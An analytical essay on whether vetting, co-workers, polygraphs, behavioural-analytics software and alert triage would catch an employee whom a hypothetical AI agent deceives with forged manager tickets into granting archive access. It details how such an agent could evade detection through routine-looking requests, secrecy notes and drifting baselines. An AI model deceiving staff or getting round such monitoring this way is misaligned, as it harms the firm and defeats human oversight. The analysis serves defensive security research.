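In 2017 GAO recommended that ODNI develop measures to evaluate continuous vetting, then called continuous evaluation. Years later, according to MeriTalk, ODNI had made enrolment a formal requirement but still had not assessed how well the programme worked. Congress then passed a law requiring such measures, according to Raw Story. In a later review, GAO found that more than 60% of the clearance data it examined from fiscal year 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete. Agencies told GAO in a survey that continuous vetting had helped them reduce risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report Says Trusted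 Workforce 2.0 Caused Enhancements, Challenges*, but this is the opinion of the people who run it.

There appears to be no published measure of how often continuous vetting finds a security breach, as opposed to an arrest or a debt. Officials could produce one by counting how many of the people later found to have caused breaches had a relevant alert beforehand. If they also recorded which of those people had been deceived, they could calculate a detection rate for deceived employees. If the argument from the records is right, that rate would probably be close to the rate at which alerts occur by coincidence.

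In July 2026, ODNI still had six priority GAO recommendations to carry out, including some on clearance IT systems and the reliability of its oversight data, according to *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026). Czyz adds two for the Defense Department, about the schedule for its new vetting IT system. The department first expected to finish the system in 2019 and now aims for the end of fiscal year 2027, so continuous vetting still runs on older software. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. The council itself rates progress on managing risk as "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late.

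A DCSA official cited by DiMolfetta says AI can cut parts of vetting from months to hours. If the agency used AI on its queue of alerts, an investigator might ask the administrator about an unpaid card bill while the requests were still arriving. That would be an improvement in the prolonged case if the deception had already affected her finances. Faster processing would not help in the routine and unusual cases, because they would produce no alerts.

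## Would colleagues, managers or interviewers notice?

Colleagues and managers are much closer to the deception than any outside database. They work alongside the administrator, some can see her tickets, and one is the manager who supposedly sent the request. DISA lists workplace reporting, along with monitoring of computer use, as a way for insider-threat programmes to find people who may be a risk. But staff learn what to report from lists of indicators based mostly on research on people who meant to do harm.

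### The critical path

One widely used theory behind such lists is the "critical path". Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), describe four things that build up, roughly in this order, before an employee turns on an organisation:

1. Personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary.
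2. Stressors, such as a death in the family, debt or a bad performance review.
3. Concerning behaviour that other people can see, such as quarrels, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
4. A poor response by the organisation, which overlooks the behaviour or handles it so harshly that the risk grows.

The hostile act comes last, usually after some planning. Very few employees go through all four stages, and good management can take a person off the path even then.

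Shaw and Sellers built the model from cases of espionage, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence. They discuss the spies Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, the leaker Chelsea Manning, and Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. They also fit the model to Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780. They cite one study in which 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol, and another in which 92% of insiders had had at least one bad experience at work before they passed secrets to a foreign government.

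These people all did harm on purpose, and the cases leave out insiders whom nobody has identified. Shaw and Sellers do not compare the figures with those for ordinary employees, many of whom could also name a bad experience at work. Their evidence that the stages come in this order is an unpublished manuscript from 2010. They acknowledge that the science of determining security risks "remains in its infancy".

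The administrator does not have to go through any of the four stages. Acting on a ticket from her manager is her job, so it takes no particular predisposition. Stress might matter a little, but because a tired or overworked person may check a request less carefully, rather than because it makes her resentful. If the grant is routine, her behaviour gives nobody cause for concern. Even if it is unusual, the grant itself is the only odd behaviour, so there is no warning before the harm. Her managers therefore have no earlier warning to mishandle, although they may have failed her by not requiring a phone call before each grant.

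Shaw and Sellers write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." The administrator is not a counterexample, because her act is not hostile and so falls outside their theory. They come closest to describing her when they mention that an insider may seek the help of "witting or unwitting others" at the planning stage, since she is an unwitting helper. The planner is the AI agent, which has none of the personal problems, such as debt, divorce or drinking, that colleagues might notice in a human planner.

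*Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, a later account of the model, also covers "crime scripts", the sequences of steps insiders follow to carry out their acts. The administrator performs one step of a script she doesn't know about. If her firm added up points for each risk factor, as Shaw and Sellers suggest investigators might, she would on average score the same as her colleagues.

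### What the lists tell staff to look for

The US government has acknowledged this limit. *Combating the Insider Threat*, an advisory from the analysis team at DHS's cybersecurity centre dated 2 May 2014, lists warning signs that "are intended to detect the malicious insider", whether people or technology pick them up. The National Security Archive at George Washington University holds a copy.

The advisory lists 16 personal characteristics and, separately, behavioural indicators. The table sorts examples from both lists by what they might reveal.

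| What the sign might reveal | Examples from DHS | Would a deceived employee show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Motive or character | Greed or financial need, reduced loyalty, narcissism, intolerance of criticism, unexpected wealth | No more often than her colleagues |
| Concealment | Working odd hours without authorisation, connecting remotely while on holiday or sick | Perhaps in the prolonged case, if the instructions lead her to work when others are away |
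| The act itself | Copying material unnecessarily, interest in matters outside her duties | Possibly in the unusual and prolonged cases, but not in the routine one |

Some of the sorting is debatable. A person who works at night may be hiding something or catching up on work, and the list also includes "notable enthusiasm for overtime", which many good employees show. Still, all 16 characteristics fall in the first row, and only two of the behavioural indicators concern what a person does with information. Even those two are meant to reveal the person's own interest. If the administrator opens an archive from a project she has never handled, a colleague may think she is interested in matters outside her duties, when it is the sender of the ticket who is interested.

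DHS also offers five theories of crime to explain why people commit such acts. According to one, people offend when they expect to gain more than they lose. The administrator makes no such calculation, because she does not think she is committing an offence. *Spy the Lie*, Noonan's (2018) review of the research for the US Department of Energy, states the assumption that insiders commit crimes because they want to, so "motive precedes opportunity". A deceived employee who has the opportunity can commit such an act without that motive.

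In its advisory, DHS notes that insiders may not know they are helping an attacker. It recommends training staff to recognise phishing, making security tools easier to use and requiring a second proof of identity at login. These measures might prevent a deception, but they do not help a colleague spot one in progress.

CISA's guide of September 2026 appears to make much the same division. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that it is meant to teach employees the behavioural indicators of risk. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) gives phishing messages and deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) as examples of AI used to trick staff. The advice it reports is again preventive: training staff in the use of AI, securing the tools they have, classifying sensitive data and reviewing the agreements that govern use of the systems. That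 would teach a colleague little about how a deceived co-worker might behave.

Measures of grievance have the same gap. Shaw and Sellers count troubling communications with colleagues, in person or online, among the concerning behaviours, and some organisations use software that scores messages for anger or resentment. Such software might have flagged Arnold, who wrote a petulant letter to Congress about how badly it had treated him. The administrator has no grievance, so her messages about the grants would probably be polite and brief. If she did sound angry that month, it would almost certainly be about something else.

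It is uncertain how well such indicators work even on malicious insiders. Noonan found that much of the support for warning signs consists of anecdotes and interviews with people in prison, and that researchers have no agreed profile of an insider. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer say that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them and that practitioners struggle to find valid signs of emerging risk. A colleague who follows the lists may therefore miss some spies, not just the administrator.

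### Why lie detection fails

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Polygraph examiners, and interviewers trained to spot deception, look for signs that a person doesn't believe what they are saying. Noonan's review covers research on several such signs, including word choice and bodily reactions, and treats deceit as an important part of how malicious insiders behave.

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In a common form of the test, some questions concern the matter under investigation, such as whether the person has ever given anyone unauthorised access, and others would make almost anybody uneasy, such as whether she has ever lied to a boss. The examiner takes a stronger reaction to the questions about the investigation as a sign of deception.

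The administrator would say that she has never given anyone unauthorised access. The answer is false, but she believes it, so there is no lie for the examiner to find. She might fail because she is nervous, as truthful people often are, but her chance of failing would be about the same as any other truthful person's, and the examiner would learn nothing about the ticket. Even a perfect lie detector would pass her, so this problem is separate from how accurate polygraphs are and from the low base rate of spies among the people who take them.

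Another form of the test checks whether the person recognizes details of an incident. The examiner reads out several possible details, only one of which is true, and watches for a stronger reaction to that one. The administrator might well react to the name of the archive because she remembers opening it, but she would also have told the examiner that she opened it if asked.

Her position changes if she learns of the damage before the interview. She may be frightened, and if she skipped a required call to her manager, she may lie about it. An examiner could in principle detect that lie but wrongly conclude that she was hiding sabotage rather than carelessness.

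### Asking who sent the request

The best argument that colleagues, managers or interviewers would notice is that a deceived employee, unlike a malicious insider, has nothing to hide. That makes lie detection weak against her, but it also means people around her can find out what happened by asking.

The answer depends heavily on how the interviewer words the question. If asked "Have you given anyone unauthorised access?", the administrator would wrongly say no, because she believes the access was authorised. The interviewer would learn more by asking for facts that she knows: "Which services have you opened this archive to, and who asked you to?" She would say that her manager had asked, and show the ticket. The interviewer could then ask the manager, who would say that he or she had sent no such request. Nobody would need to judge whether the administrator is honest. A malicious insider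 asked the same two questions would have to invent an instruction or admit that there was none.

The employee may expose the deception without an interview. She might tell her manager in passing that the archive is open, and learn that the manager never asked for it. She might also copy the manager into a message, or ask a colleague why the service needs the files. This is more likely in an unusual case than in a routine one.

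A series of requests gives her more chances to mention one to her manager. Suppose each request has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of coming up in conversation with her manager, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of six comes up is then 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The true figure could be lower, because someone who hasn't mentioned the first three requests probably no longer thinks such requests are worth mentioning.

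The argument from openness is strong, but it depends on somebody asking the question and checking the answer. In routine cases, nobody has a reason to ask until the damage appears. Aviv Nahum of Above Security complains, in SecureWorld's article on the CISA guide, that most organisations reconstruct an insider incident only after the personnel or legal department has raised a concern. By then, the administrator's frank answer would help the investigators but come too late to protect the archive.

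A deceived employee's sincerity makes colleagues less likely to check her explanation. If one asks why she is opening an unfamiliar archive, she will say without hesitation that her manager wants it. Most colleagues would believe her and ask nothing more, though an evasive answer might have made them curious. The deception comes out only if one of them asks the manager in person or by phone, because a question typed into the ticket may reach only the agent that wrote the ticket.

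Firms can make such a conversation more likely. CISA recommends forming groups of physical security, personnel, IT, legal and privacy staff to assess concerning activity, according to Security Today. If such a group discussed the grant and asked the manager about it, the group would soon discover that the ticket was false. But it would first need a reason to discuss the grant.

### How often colleagues speak up

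Evidence on what colleagues notice comes almost entirely from malicious cases. Shaw and Sellers cite a US Secret Service study of insider attacks on computer systems in banking and finance. In 37% of the attacks, the planning was noticeable in some way. Most of the signs were online, and the insider's offline behaviour showed signs of planning in only a third of these attacks, or about 12% of the total. In 31% of all the attacks, someone else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. Co-workers were among those who knew in 64% of these cases, or about one attack in five overall.

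These figures cannot tell us whether colleagues usually keep quiet, because the study covers attacks that took place. If a colleague reports a plan early enough, the attack may never happen, so the study largely misses the cases where reporting worked. Shaw and Sellers write that people hold back because they fear wrecking someone's career, fear retaliation, or think that management favours the person concerned, but they do not say how often this happens.

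Some of these reasons would carry less weight in the administrator's case. Her colleagues could ask her manager about the archive as an ordinary work question, without accusing her of anything, which would be much easier than reporting her to the security office. They might also know more about what she is doing than the bankers' colleagues did, since she has no reason to hide it from them. But they would probably see a competent administrator doing her job. Mika Aalto, head of the security firm Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that looking for insider threats is like looking for "needles in boxes of needles", because everyone under observation is an authorised user at work. He would prefer to treat employees as a network of human sensors and coach them as situations arise, instead of relying on surveillance and yearly training. That approach would suit deceived employees better than one that teaches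 staff to suspect each other, though he gives no figures on how many deceptions it catches.

There is also no good count of how deceptions at work come to light. For each deceived employee, investigators would have to record who first had doubts, what prompted those doubts and whether the harm had already happened. They would also need to include attempts that failed because someone asked a question, and firms have little reason to record those.

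### What a request for secrecy changes

The note in the prolonged case removes much of the advantage of openness. The administrator no longer chats about the grants, and when a colleague asks, she may change the subject. Suppose the note cuts the chance that any one request comes up in conversation with her manager from 10% to 2%. Over six requests, the chance that at least one comes up falls from 47% to about 11%.

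She has also begun to look like a malicious insider. Her colleagues see that she is evasive about part of her work and perhaps stays late to do it, and their training has taught them to take these signs seriously. If one of them reports her, the security office could still uncover the deception, provided it asks who gave her the instructions before judging her character.

The administrator could keep the secret and still discuss it privately with her manager, because she believes the manager wrote the note. A remark such as "I've done the last of those archives" would be enough to alert the manager. But people who have promised to keep quiet about a subject often avoid it altogether, even with those who already know, and she may assume that the manager would rather not talk about it in the office.

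The note is evidence of deception because it discourages her from having the conversations that would test whether the request is genuine. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest managers send similar notes. Suppose that a quarter of deceptive requests come with a demand for secrecy. In an office where only 0.5% of genuine requests do, such a demand multiplies the odds of deception by 50. In a cleared workplace, where there is the most to protect but 10% of genuine requests come with such a demand, it multiplies the odds by only 2.5.

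Staff can still learn something from the kind of secrecy the note demands. A genuine restriction on a classified project limits who may see the information, but a security officer can normally confirm that the restriction exists. A demand that the administrator tell nobody at all, including the security office, is much harder to explain innocently. A colleague who watches only her behaviour cannot see this difference, because it is in the note, which at first she may be the only person to have read.

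## Can software that learns normal behaviour flag the act?

The firm's computers record the administrator's grant as soon as she makes it, as part of user activity monitoring, while colleagues and interviewers learn about it only if they ask her. Behavioural analytics uses these records and could flag her act on the first day of the deception, but only if the act looks abnormal.

### From a log entry to an alert

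The software starts with logs, which are lists of time-stamped events such as logins, web visits, emails, opened files and connected USB drives. It condenses them into features, numbers that describe one person's activity over a fixed period. *The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 studies and found that the standard period is a day and that typical features are counts, such as the number of emails sent. The administrator's features might include how many permissions she grants and how much data she exports.

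The software then compares each day with a baseline. It can build the baseline from her own past or from her peers, meaning people who do similar work or work closely with her. A peer baseline is especially useful when she has just changed jobs, because her past is a poor guide to her new work. If the resulting anomaly score passes the firm's chosen threshold, the software raises an alert for an analyst to review. With a lower threshold, the software catches more harmful acts but also raises more false alarms.

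One of the simplest scores is the z-score:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is today's value, the mean is her usual value, and the standard deviation measures how much the value varies from day to day. Suppose the firm sets its threshold at 3.

In the routine case, she grants an average of 4 permissions a day, with a standard deviation of 2. The false ticket leads her to grant a fifth, so her score is (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5. If her daily counts roughly follow a bell curve, she scores at least 0.5 on about three ordinary days in ten. A threshold low enough to catch this grant would raise alerts about her, and about most of her colleagues, every few days.

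Now suppose the ticket is for something outside her normal work, such as exporting a project's files. She exports an average of 2 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 3 GB, but exports 40 GB that day to complete the ticket. Her score is (40 − 2) / 3, or about 12.7, far above the threshold.

Other methods learn how features go together. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a day's features into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the features from them. Researchers often train it on normal activity alone, so it becomes good at rebuilding normal days and bad at rebuilding unfamiliar ones. The difference between the original and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score. If an administrator's grants usually match her tickets, a day with two tickets and eight grants would produce a large error, even if neither number was unusual by itself.

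Software that learns normal behaviour would help catch a malicious insider who opens archives without a ticket. In the invented case, however, every grant of access has a ticket, so it fits the usual pattern. A deceived employee tends to leave normal paperwork because she thinks she is doing normal work.

### Unusual acts and harmful acts

The software can flag the export without evidence of motive, so the administrator would get the same scores if she were a spy or if a thief were using her account. But it measures how unusual an act is, not how harmful, so it would not flag the routine case.

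Whether the software flags an unusual act depends on which features it uses. If the administrator grants access to an archive from a project she has never handled, a daily count of grants would again score 0.5, because she has still made only one extra grant. To flag the act, the software has to record which archive she granted access to and whether people in her position normally deal with it.

Google has used a system of this kind since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how it pairs two types of neural network. One type processes facts about the person, including her type of job and the people she meets, reviews code with or shares a manager with. The other processes facts about the document or site she is opening, mainly who has opened it before. The networks train on real pairs, each made up of a person and a document or site she opened, and on random mismatches.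 They learn to place the two members of a real pair close together and those of a mismatch far apart. The system then flags an event as suspicious if the distance is large.

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, ranking events in this way is the same as ranking them by a ratio called lift:

lift = P(act | context) / P(act)

The lift is the probability of the act for someone in her position divided by its probability for anyone in the company. Suppose 1 in 1,000 events in the log concern a certain archive. If the figure for people in her position is 1 in 100, the lift is 10 and her act is normal. If it is 1 in 100,000, the lift is 0.01 and her act is suspicious. Accessing a rarely used archive is therefore not enough on its own to raise the alarm.

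Facade would need some changes to cover the administrator. It scores people who open documents, database tables and internal sites, whereas she gives the software service access to the archive. Kantchelian and colleagues say a new type of event can be easy to add if a log records the resource, the person and the time. But Facade is not designed for service accounts or AI agents, so it would not check what the service did with the archive afterwards.

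Some designs weaken the advantage of ignoring motive. Jurišić and Tomičić found several studies that give more weight to anomalies when the user has a risk-prone personality profile. A deceived employee is no more likely than her colleagues to have such a profile, so the weighting would tend to lower her priority for review. Other systems wait for two different warning signs before they escalate a case. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested AI models on simulated company records and found that this rule misses careless insiders who leave only one kind of trace. It could miss the administrator's single odd grant for the same reason.

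### When the baseline moves

People's work changes, so a baseline has to change with it. As a result, the software may come to treat repeated unusual acts as normal. If the administrator's export baseline covers 20 earlier days and each new day is added to it, the first 40 GB export scores 12.7 but also raises the mean and standard deviation. If she exports the same amount on each of the next two days, the scores are about 4.2 and 3.1.

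*Filter-then-Verify* (Khadka, Koirala and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper fall in scores, using real email from Enron, an American energy company, with invented attacks added. One attack came from a hijacked employee account. An older method with a rolling baseline scored that account at 30.00 when it first departed from its past pattern, and at 1.30 a day later.

When the deception is prolonged, the first unusual request is therefore the best chance to detect it. If an analyst dismisses that alert, later ones may be weaker or never come. Facade has a milder version of this problem. It gives a high score the first time someone opens a resource, but the score drops when they open it repeatedly.

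If every request is close to her normal work, no single day will stand out, but a longer period might. Jurišić and Tomičić report that methods which combine sessions, days and weeks are proving better at catching slow attacks. Over 30 working days the administrator would normally grant 120 permissions, and if the days vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √30, or about 11. One extra grant every day would put her only 0.5 standard deviations above normal each day, but 2.7 above over the whole period. But six false tickets over those six weeks would bring her total to only 126, about 0.5 standard deviations above normal.

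Published tests can make this problem look easier than it is. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) describes a model that learns only from the normal periods before and after each insider's attack. The researchers could exclude the attacks because they had planted them and knew the dates, but a firm that has not discovered a deception cannot remove it from the baseline. A little contamination may not matter much. Kantchelian and colleagues copied attacks into Facade's training data as if they were harmless, and Facade could still find some of them when there were a few copies but failed when there were many.

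### Who the insiders in the test data are

Companies rarely share logs of real insider attacks, so most researchers use synthetic data. The most popular collection, the CERT datasets, comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a company called ExactData. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer say they used synthetic data because suitable real data were so hard to obtain. The CERT datasets simulate about 500 days of logins, web use, file transfers, email and device use at an invented organisation, and include a personality profile of each user.

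Release 4.2 has 1,000 users, of whom 70 are insiders, or about 1 in 14. Release 6.2 has 4,000 users and only 5 insiders, or 1 in 800, which is more realistic and makes the insiders much harder to find. Nearly half of the studies that Jurišić and Tomičić reviewed used release 4.2, and fewer than a quarter used release 6.2.

The insiders in release 6.2 follow five scenarios:

1. A user starts logging in after hours, copies data to removable drives, uploads it to WikiLeaks and then leaves the organisation.
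2. A user looks for work with competitors and steals data on a thumb drive.
3. A system administrator steals a supervisor's password by recording keystrokes, then sends an alarming email to many people.
4. A user logs in to someone else's machine, searches for files and emails them home over three months.
5. A user affected by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

None of these insiders is a deceived employee. The supervisor in the third scenario is innocent, but someone else is using the supervisor's account. The recipients of the alarming email may believe it, but they do nothing harmful as a result in the scenario. Flynt also lists the lack of social engineering as one of the dataset's limitations. A detection rate on CERT data therefore measures detection of deliberate leakers, thieves and saboteurs.

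The Software Engineering Institute is interested in unintentional insiders despite the omission. Its *Insider Threat Overview* (2017), a set of course slides, has a module on them. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues at the institute have also worked with real logs, adding fictional attacks to the activity of real users in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. This makes the background activity more realistic, but the attackers are still malicious.

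The insiders in the CERT data also leave more evidence than the administrator would. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts about 32.8 million activities in release 4.2, including 7,316 abnormal ones by the 70 insiders. That is about 105 per insider, while the administrator carries out only one harmful act in either the routine or the unusual case.

### Results on simulated companies

In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested four detection methods on CERT release 6.2 and on three companies they simulated. AI agents played 20 employees at each company for a month, and some carried out attacks. The table gives results for DS-IID, the method that did best on the CERT data. It combines an autoencoder with a network that processes sequences of activity.

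| Test data | Share of attacks found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| CERT release 6.2 | 95% | 96% |
| Simulated technology company | 95% | 73% |
| Simulated finance company | 79% | 78% |
| Simulated medical institution | 78% | 86% |

The excellent CERT results probably come from an easy test. Yu and colleagues also report that DS-IID classified 97% of items correctly, which fits the figures in the table only if about a third of the test items were attacks. In a real company, almost none would be. The same figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Kantchelian and colleagues say that even the 1% rate common in research on CERT data would be unacceptable at Google, where it would produce far more alerts than analysts could review.

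Models trained on CERT data also did badly when Yu and colleagues tested them on the simulated companies. The models typically flagged all the harmless activity as well. One reason may be that the CERT data are not very realistic. Five security experts rated samples of them 1.78 out of 5 for realism on average, compared with 4.20 for the simulated companies.

The methods are hard to rank because researchers split the data and choose their harmless examples differently. Flynt cites 0.89 as the best F1 score he knows of on release 6.2 (F1 combines the two columns in the table), but Yu and colleagues had reported 0.955 on the same release the year before. A low false-alarm figure is also not enough to judge a method. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) includes a method that raised only 0.42 false alarms a day on release 4.2 but found almost none of the insiders.

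Two of the 15 attack types in the simulated companies involve an "unintentional user", Yu and colleagues' term for well-meaning staff who are careless with passwords or settings, or who fall for phishing. Some of these users could be deceived employees. But the results in the table combine all 15 types, so a method could score well overall while missing every unintentional user.

Flynt's simulation includes a deception by phone, which appears in the records as a call to an employee followed by a successful login to that employee's account. Software that examines one person at a time cannot detect this, because neither event is suspicious on its own. Among the ten AI models Flynt tested, the better ones spotted the attack and cleared the account's owner, while weaker ones spotted it but misclassified the victim. This deception is closer to the administrator's case than anything in the CERT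 data, but the attacker carries out the harmful login, whereas the administrator makes the grant herself.

### A test on real staff

The most informative test took place at Google, amid the normal activity of more than 100,000 employees. Kantchelian and colleagues asked 15 employees to act as malicious insiders for two weeks. The volunteers used the access they already had and chose from four goals, such as finding the design of an unreleased device or details of unpublished AI research. Nobody told them which files to look for. Investigators later matched 980 logged events to the attacks.

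Facade then ranked staff every day by how suspicious their previous week looked. If analysts reviewed the top 10 people each day, they would reach 3 or 4 of the 15 attackers (20% to 27%), and less than 0.01% of the workforce would be falsely flagged per day. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that an analyst would recognise an attacker after opening the case. They argue that keeping false alarms this low requires missing many attackers.

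The result is encouraging for acts that are unusual for the employee. The volunteers were looking for information outside their normal area of work, and Facade picked out some of them without information about their motives. A deceived employee who opened the same files would have received the same scores. But the volunteers left an average of about 65 events each, and the administrator might leave only one. Some single events still stood out strongly. Analysts would have found the most suspicious one by reviewing only the top 3 events in every million.

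Kantchelian and colleagues include employees who have been "misled or tricked" among the threats that Facade should detect. However, their example is an outsider using stolen credentials, and they assume that such an account will behave unusually for its owner's role. No volunteer played an employee who believed that a false request was genuine. The researchers also say that Facade cannot detect harmful acts that look the same as everyday work, which is exactly the routine case. Google relies on other defences for those acts.

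Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, has another system in daily use. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system reduced the manual work of reviewing security logs by about 90%. That figure does not measure how many insiders the system found or missed.

### Relationships instead of totals

Software can also look at who deals with whom. In the Enron study, Khadka and colleagues at first scored each sender's total number of emails per day. They call this measure ineffective for established insiders because one harmful message is lost among the legitimate ones, though they did not test this separately on insiders. So they instead counted the messages between each pair of people and compared the style of each message with the sender's last 50. Across all five of their invented attack campaigns, total volume alone caught about 20% of the attacks.

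In one campaign, the hijacked account sent 24 messages to a colleague over more than five months. The general method found 18 of them (75.0%), and 70.8% of its flags were correct. With the additions for insiders and a lower threshold, it found 20 (83.3%), only two more, and 78.4% of its flags were correct.

The approach might still help the administrator, because it can detect the false request before she acts on it. Suppose her manager normally sends her about 3 access requests in six weeks, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Six false requests would bring the total to 9, which scores 3.5 and passes the threshold. The same six requests added only 0.5 to the score for her total grants over that period, because she also makes 120 grants for everyone else.

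The software could also check whether her manager has ever dealt with the archive, whether the service has used similar archives before, and whether the administrator has worked on the project. In the unusual case, at least one of these links would be new. If the log shows that the ticket came from the AI agent's account, a request from that account to her could also be a new link.

New links are common in any office, however, because people join projects and managers take on new duties. When Khadka and colleagues looked only at unusual relationships, they caught 61% of the attacks, but only about 2% of their flags were correct. Adding the other measures and an analysis of the text raised that to 92%. A ticket often has only a line or two of text, so there would be little to analyse.

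In the routine case, the relationships may look as normal as the grant of access itself. If the manager often requests access to that archive, the service already uses similar archives, and the manager is listed in the log as the sender, past activity offers no basis for distinguishing the false ticket from a real one.

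## If an alert is raised, would investigators read it correctly?

An alert does not protect the archive by itself. Someone at the records administrator's firm has to open it, work out what it means and act on it. Catching a deceived employee therefore takes two steps, and the overall chance is the product of the two:

chance of catching the case = s × r

Here s is the detection rate, the share of harmful cases that raise an alert, and r is the share of those alerts that the reviewer reads correctly. Tests of detection software mostly measure s. The test of Facade at Google, for example, assumed that analysts would recognise an attacker, which in effect set r at 1. That assumption is doubtful when the employee has been deceived.

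### How many alerts are true

The reviewer's task depends on how many false alarms arrive with each true one. Suppose a firm has N staff, and a share b of them (the base rate) do harm under deception in a given year. The check flags a share s of these people, which gives b·s·N true alerts. It also flags a share f of everyone else, the false-alarm rate, which gives (1 − b)·f·N false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts, N cancels out:

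share of alerts that are true = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose a firm has 50,000 staff, of whom 5 do harm under deception in a year, so b is 0.0001. The check has a detection rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The first row of the table gives the result for these figures, and the other two rows change one figure at a time.

| Assumptions | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
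| s = 0.6, f = 0.01 | 3 | about 500 | 0.6% |
| s = 1, f = 0.01 | 5 | about 500 | 1.0% |
| s = 0.6, f = 0.001 | 3 | about 50 | 5.7% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth makes each alert more than nine times as likely to be true, while perfect detection barely changes that likelihood. Axelsson (1999) made this point about intrusion-detection software in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits its performance. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), still counts this problem as a primary cause of alert fatigue, where analysts get so many false alarms that they start to miss real attacks.

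Facade falsely flagged less than 0.01% of staff per day, which can't be compared directly with the example's 1% per year. At 0.01% a day, a firm of 50,000 would have 5 false alerts a day, or about 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. However, the example counts only deceived employees as true cases. The same check would also pick up some spies and stolen accounts, so the share of alerts worth pursuing would be somewhat higher than 0.6%.

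The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) presents a similar calculation. It assumes 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. If examiners set the threshold to catch most of the spies, 8 spies fail the test along with 1,598 loyal employees, so about 0.5% of those who fail are spies. If they set it to spare loyal staff, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. A polygraph is no use against a sincere false belief, but the same arithmetic applies to any test for something rare.

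The council also compared polygraph screening with medicine, where doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with an imperfect test when a more accurate one is available for people who test positive. The council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. An investigator can check a false instruction, at least in principle, by asking the supposed sender whether they sent it.

### An explanation with paperwork

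Suppose the software flags the administrator for granting access to an archive from a project she has never handled. When an analyst asks why she did it, she says her manager asked her to and sends the ticket. She believes what she says, the ticket is in the firm's own system, and its date and details match the log. An analyst looking for a motive finds none and closes the case.

A deceived employee's story fits the records because the deception produced those records. The evidence that normally clears an innocent employee therefore clears her too, and asking her more questions about herself would probably only strengthen the impression that nothing is wrong.

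If one true alert in five survives this kind of review (another illustrative figure), r is 0.2 and the overall chance falls from 60% to 12%. The firm in the example would then recognise about 3 of 25 cases over five years, and its analysts would still have to handle some 500 false alerts a year.

Now suppose the analyst phones the manager, and this exposes the deception in nine cases out of ten. The overall chance of exposing it rises to 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, without the analyst having to become a better judge of people. The firm would have to make about 503 calls a year, roughly two every working day. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 126 hours, which is not much for a firm of that size.

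The call would not always work. A busy manager who doesn't remember the request might still say that it sounds right. The agent might also have deceived the manager first, so the manager really did send the ticket and will confirm it. The call also happens only after an alert. In the routine case, s is close to the false-alarm rate of 1%, so even perfect review would catch only about 1% of such cases.

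In the prolonged case, the analyst may make the opposite mistake. The administrator may be evasive because she was asked for secrecy, and the analyst may take her for a malicious insider. The firm might then suspend her and consider the matter settled, while the agent sends its next request to whoever takes over her work.

### How analysts review alerts

The best evidence on r comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Insider-threat teams instead investigate named people and can draw on personnel files and interviews. But both kinds of team have to decide, mostly from logs and explanations, whether an odd event is innocent.

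Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres. One survey respondent said about 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. The title comes from an interviewee who said 99% of the alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them".

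Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of the alarms interviewees called "false positives" were what one of them termed benign triggers, in which the software had correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. This may explain why an earlier study found that analysts did not regard false positives as a serious problem.

The administrator's alert looks just like a benign trigger, since the software has correctly found an unusual grant and the ticket gives a business reason for it. Analysts learn to look for this kind of reason, and the interviewees wanted better records of system changes so that they could dismiss such alarms faster. Some centres also judge analysts by how many cases they close, which gives them little incentive to question a ticket that seems to be in order.

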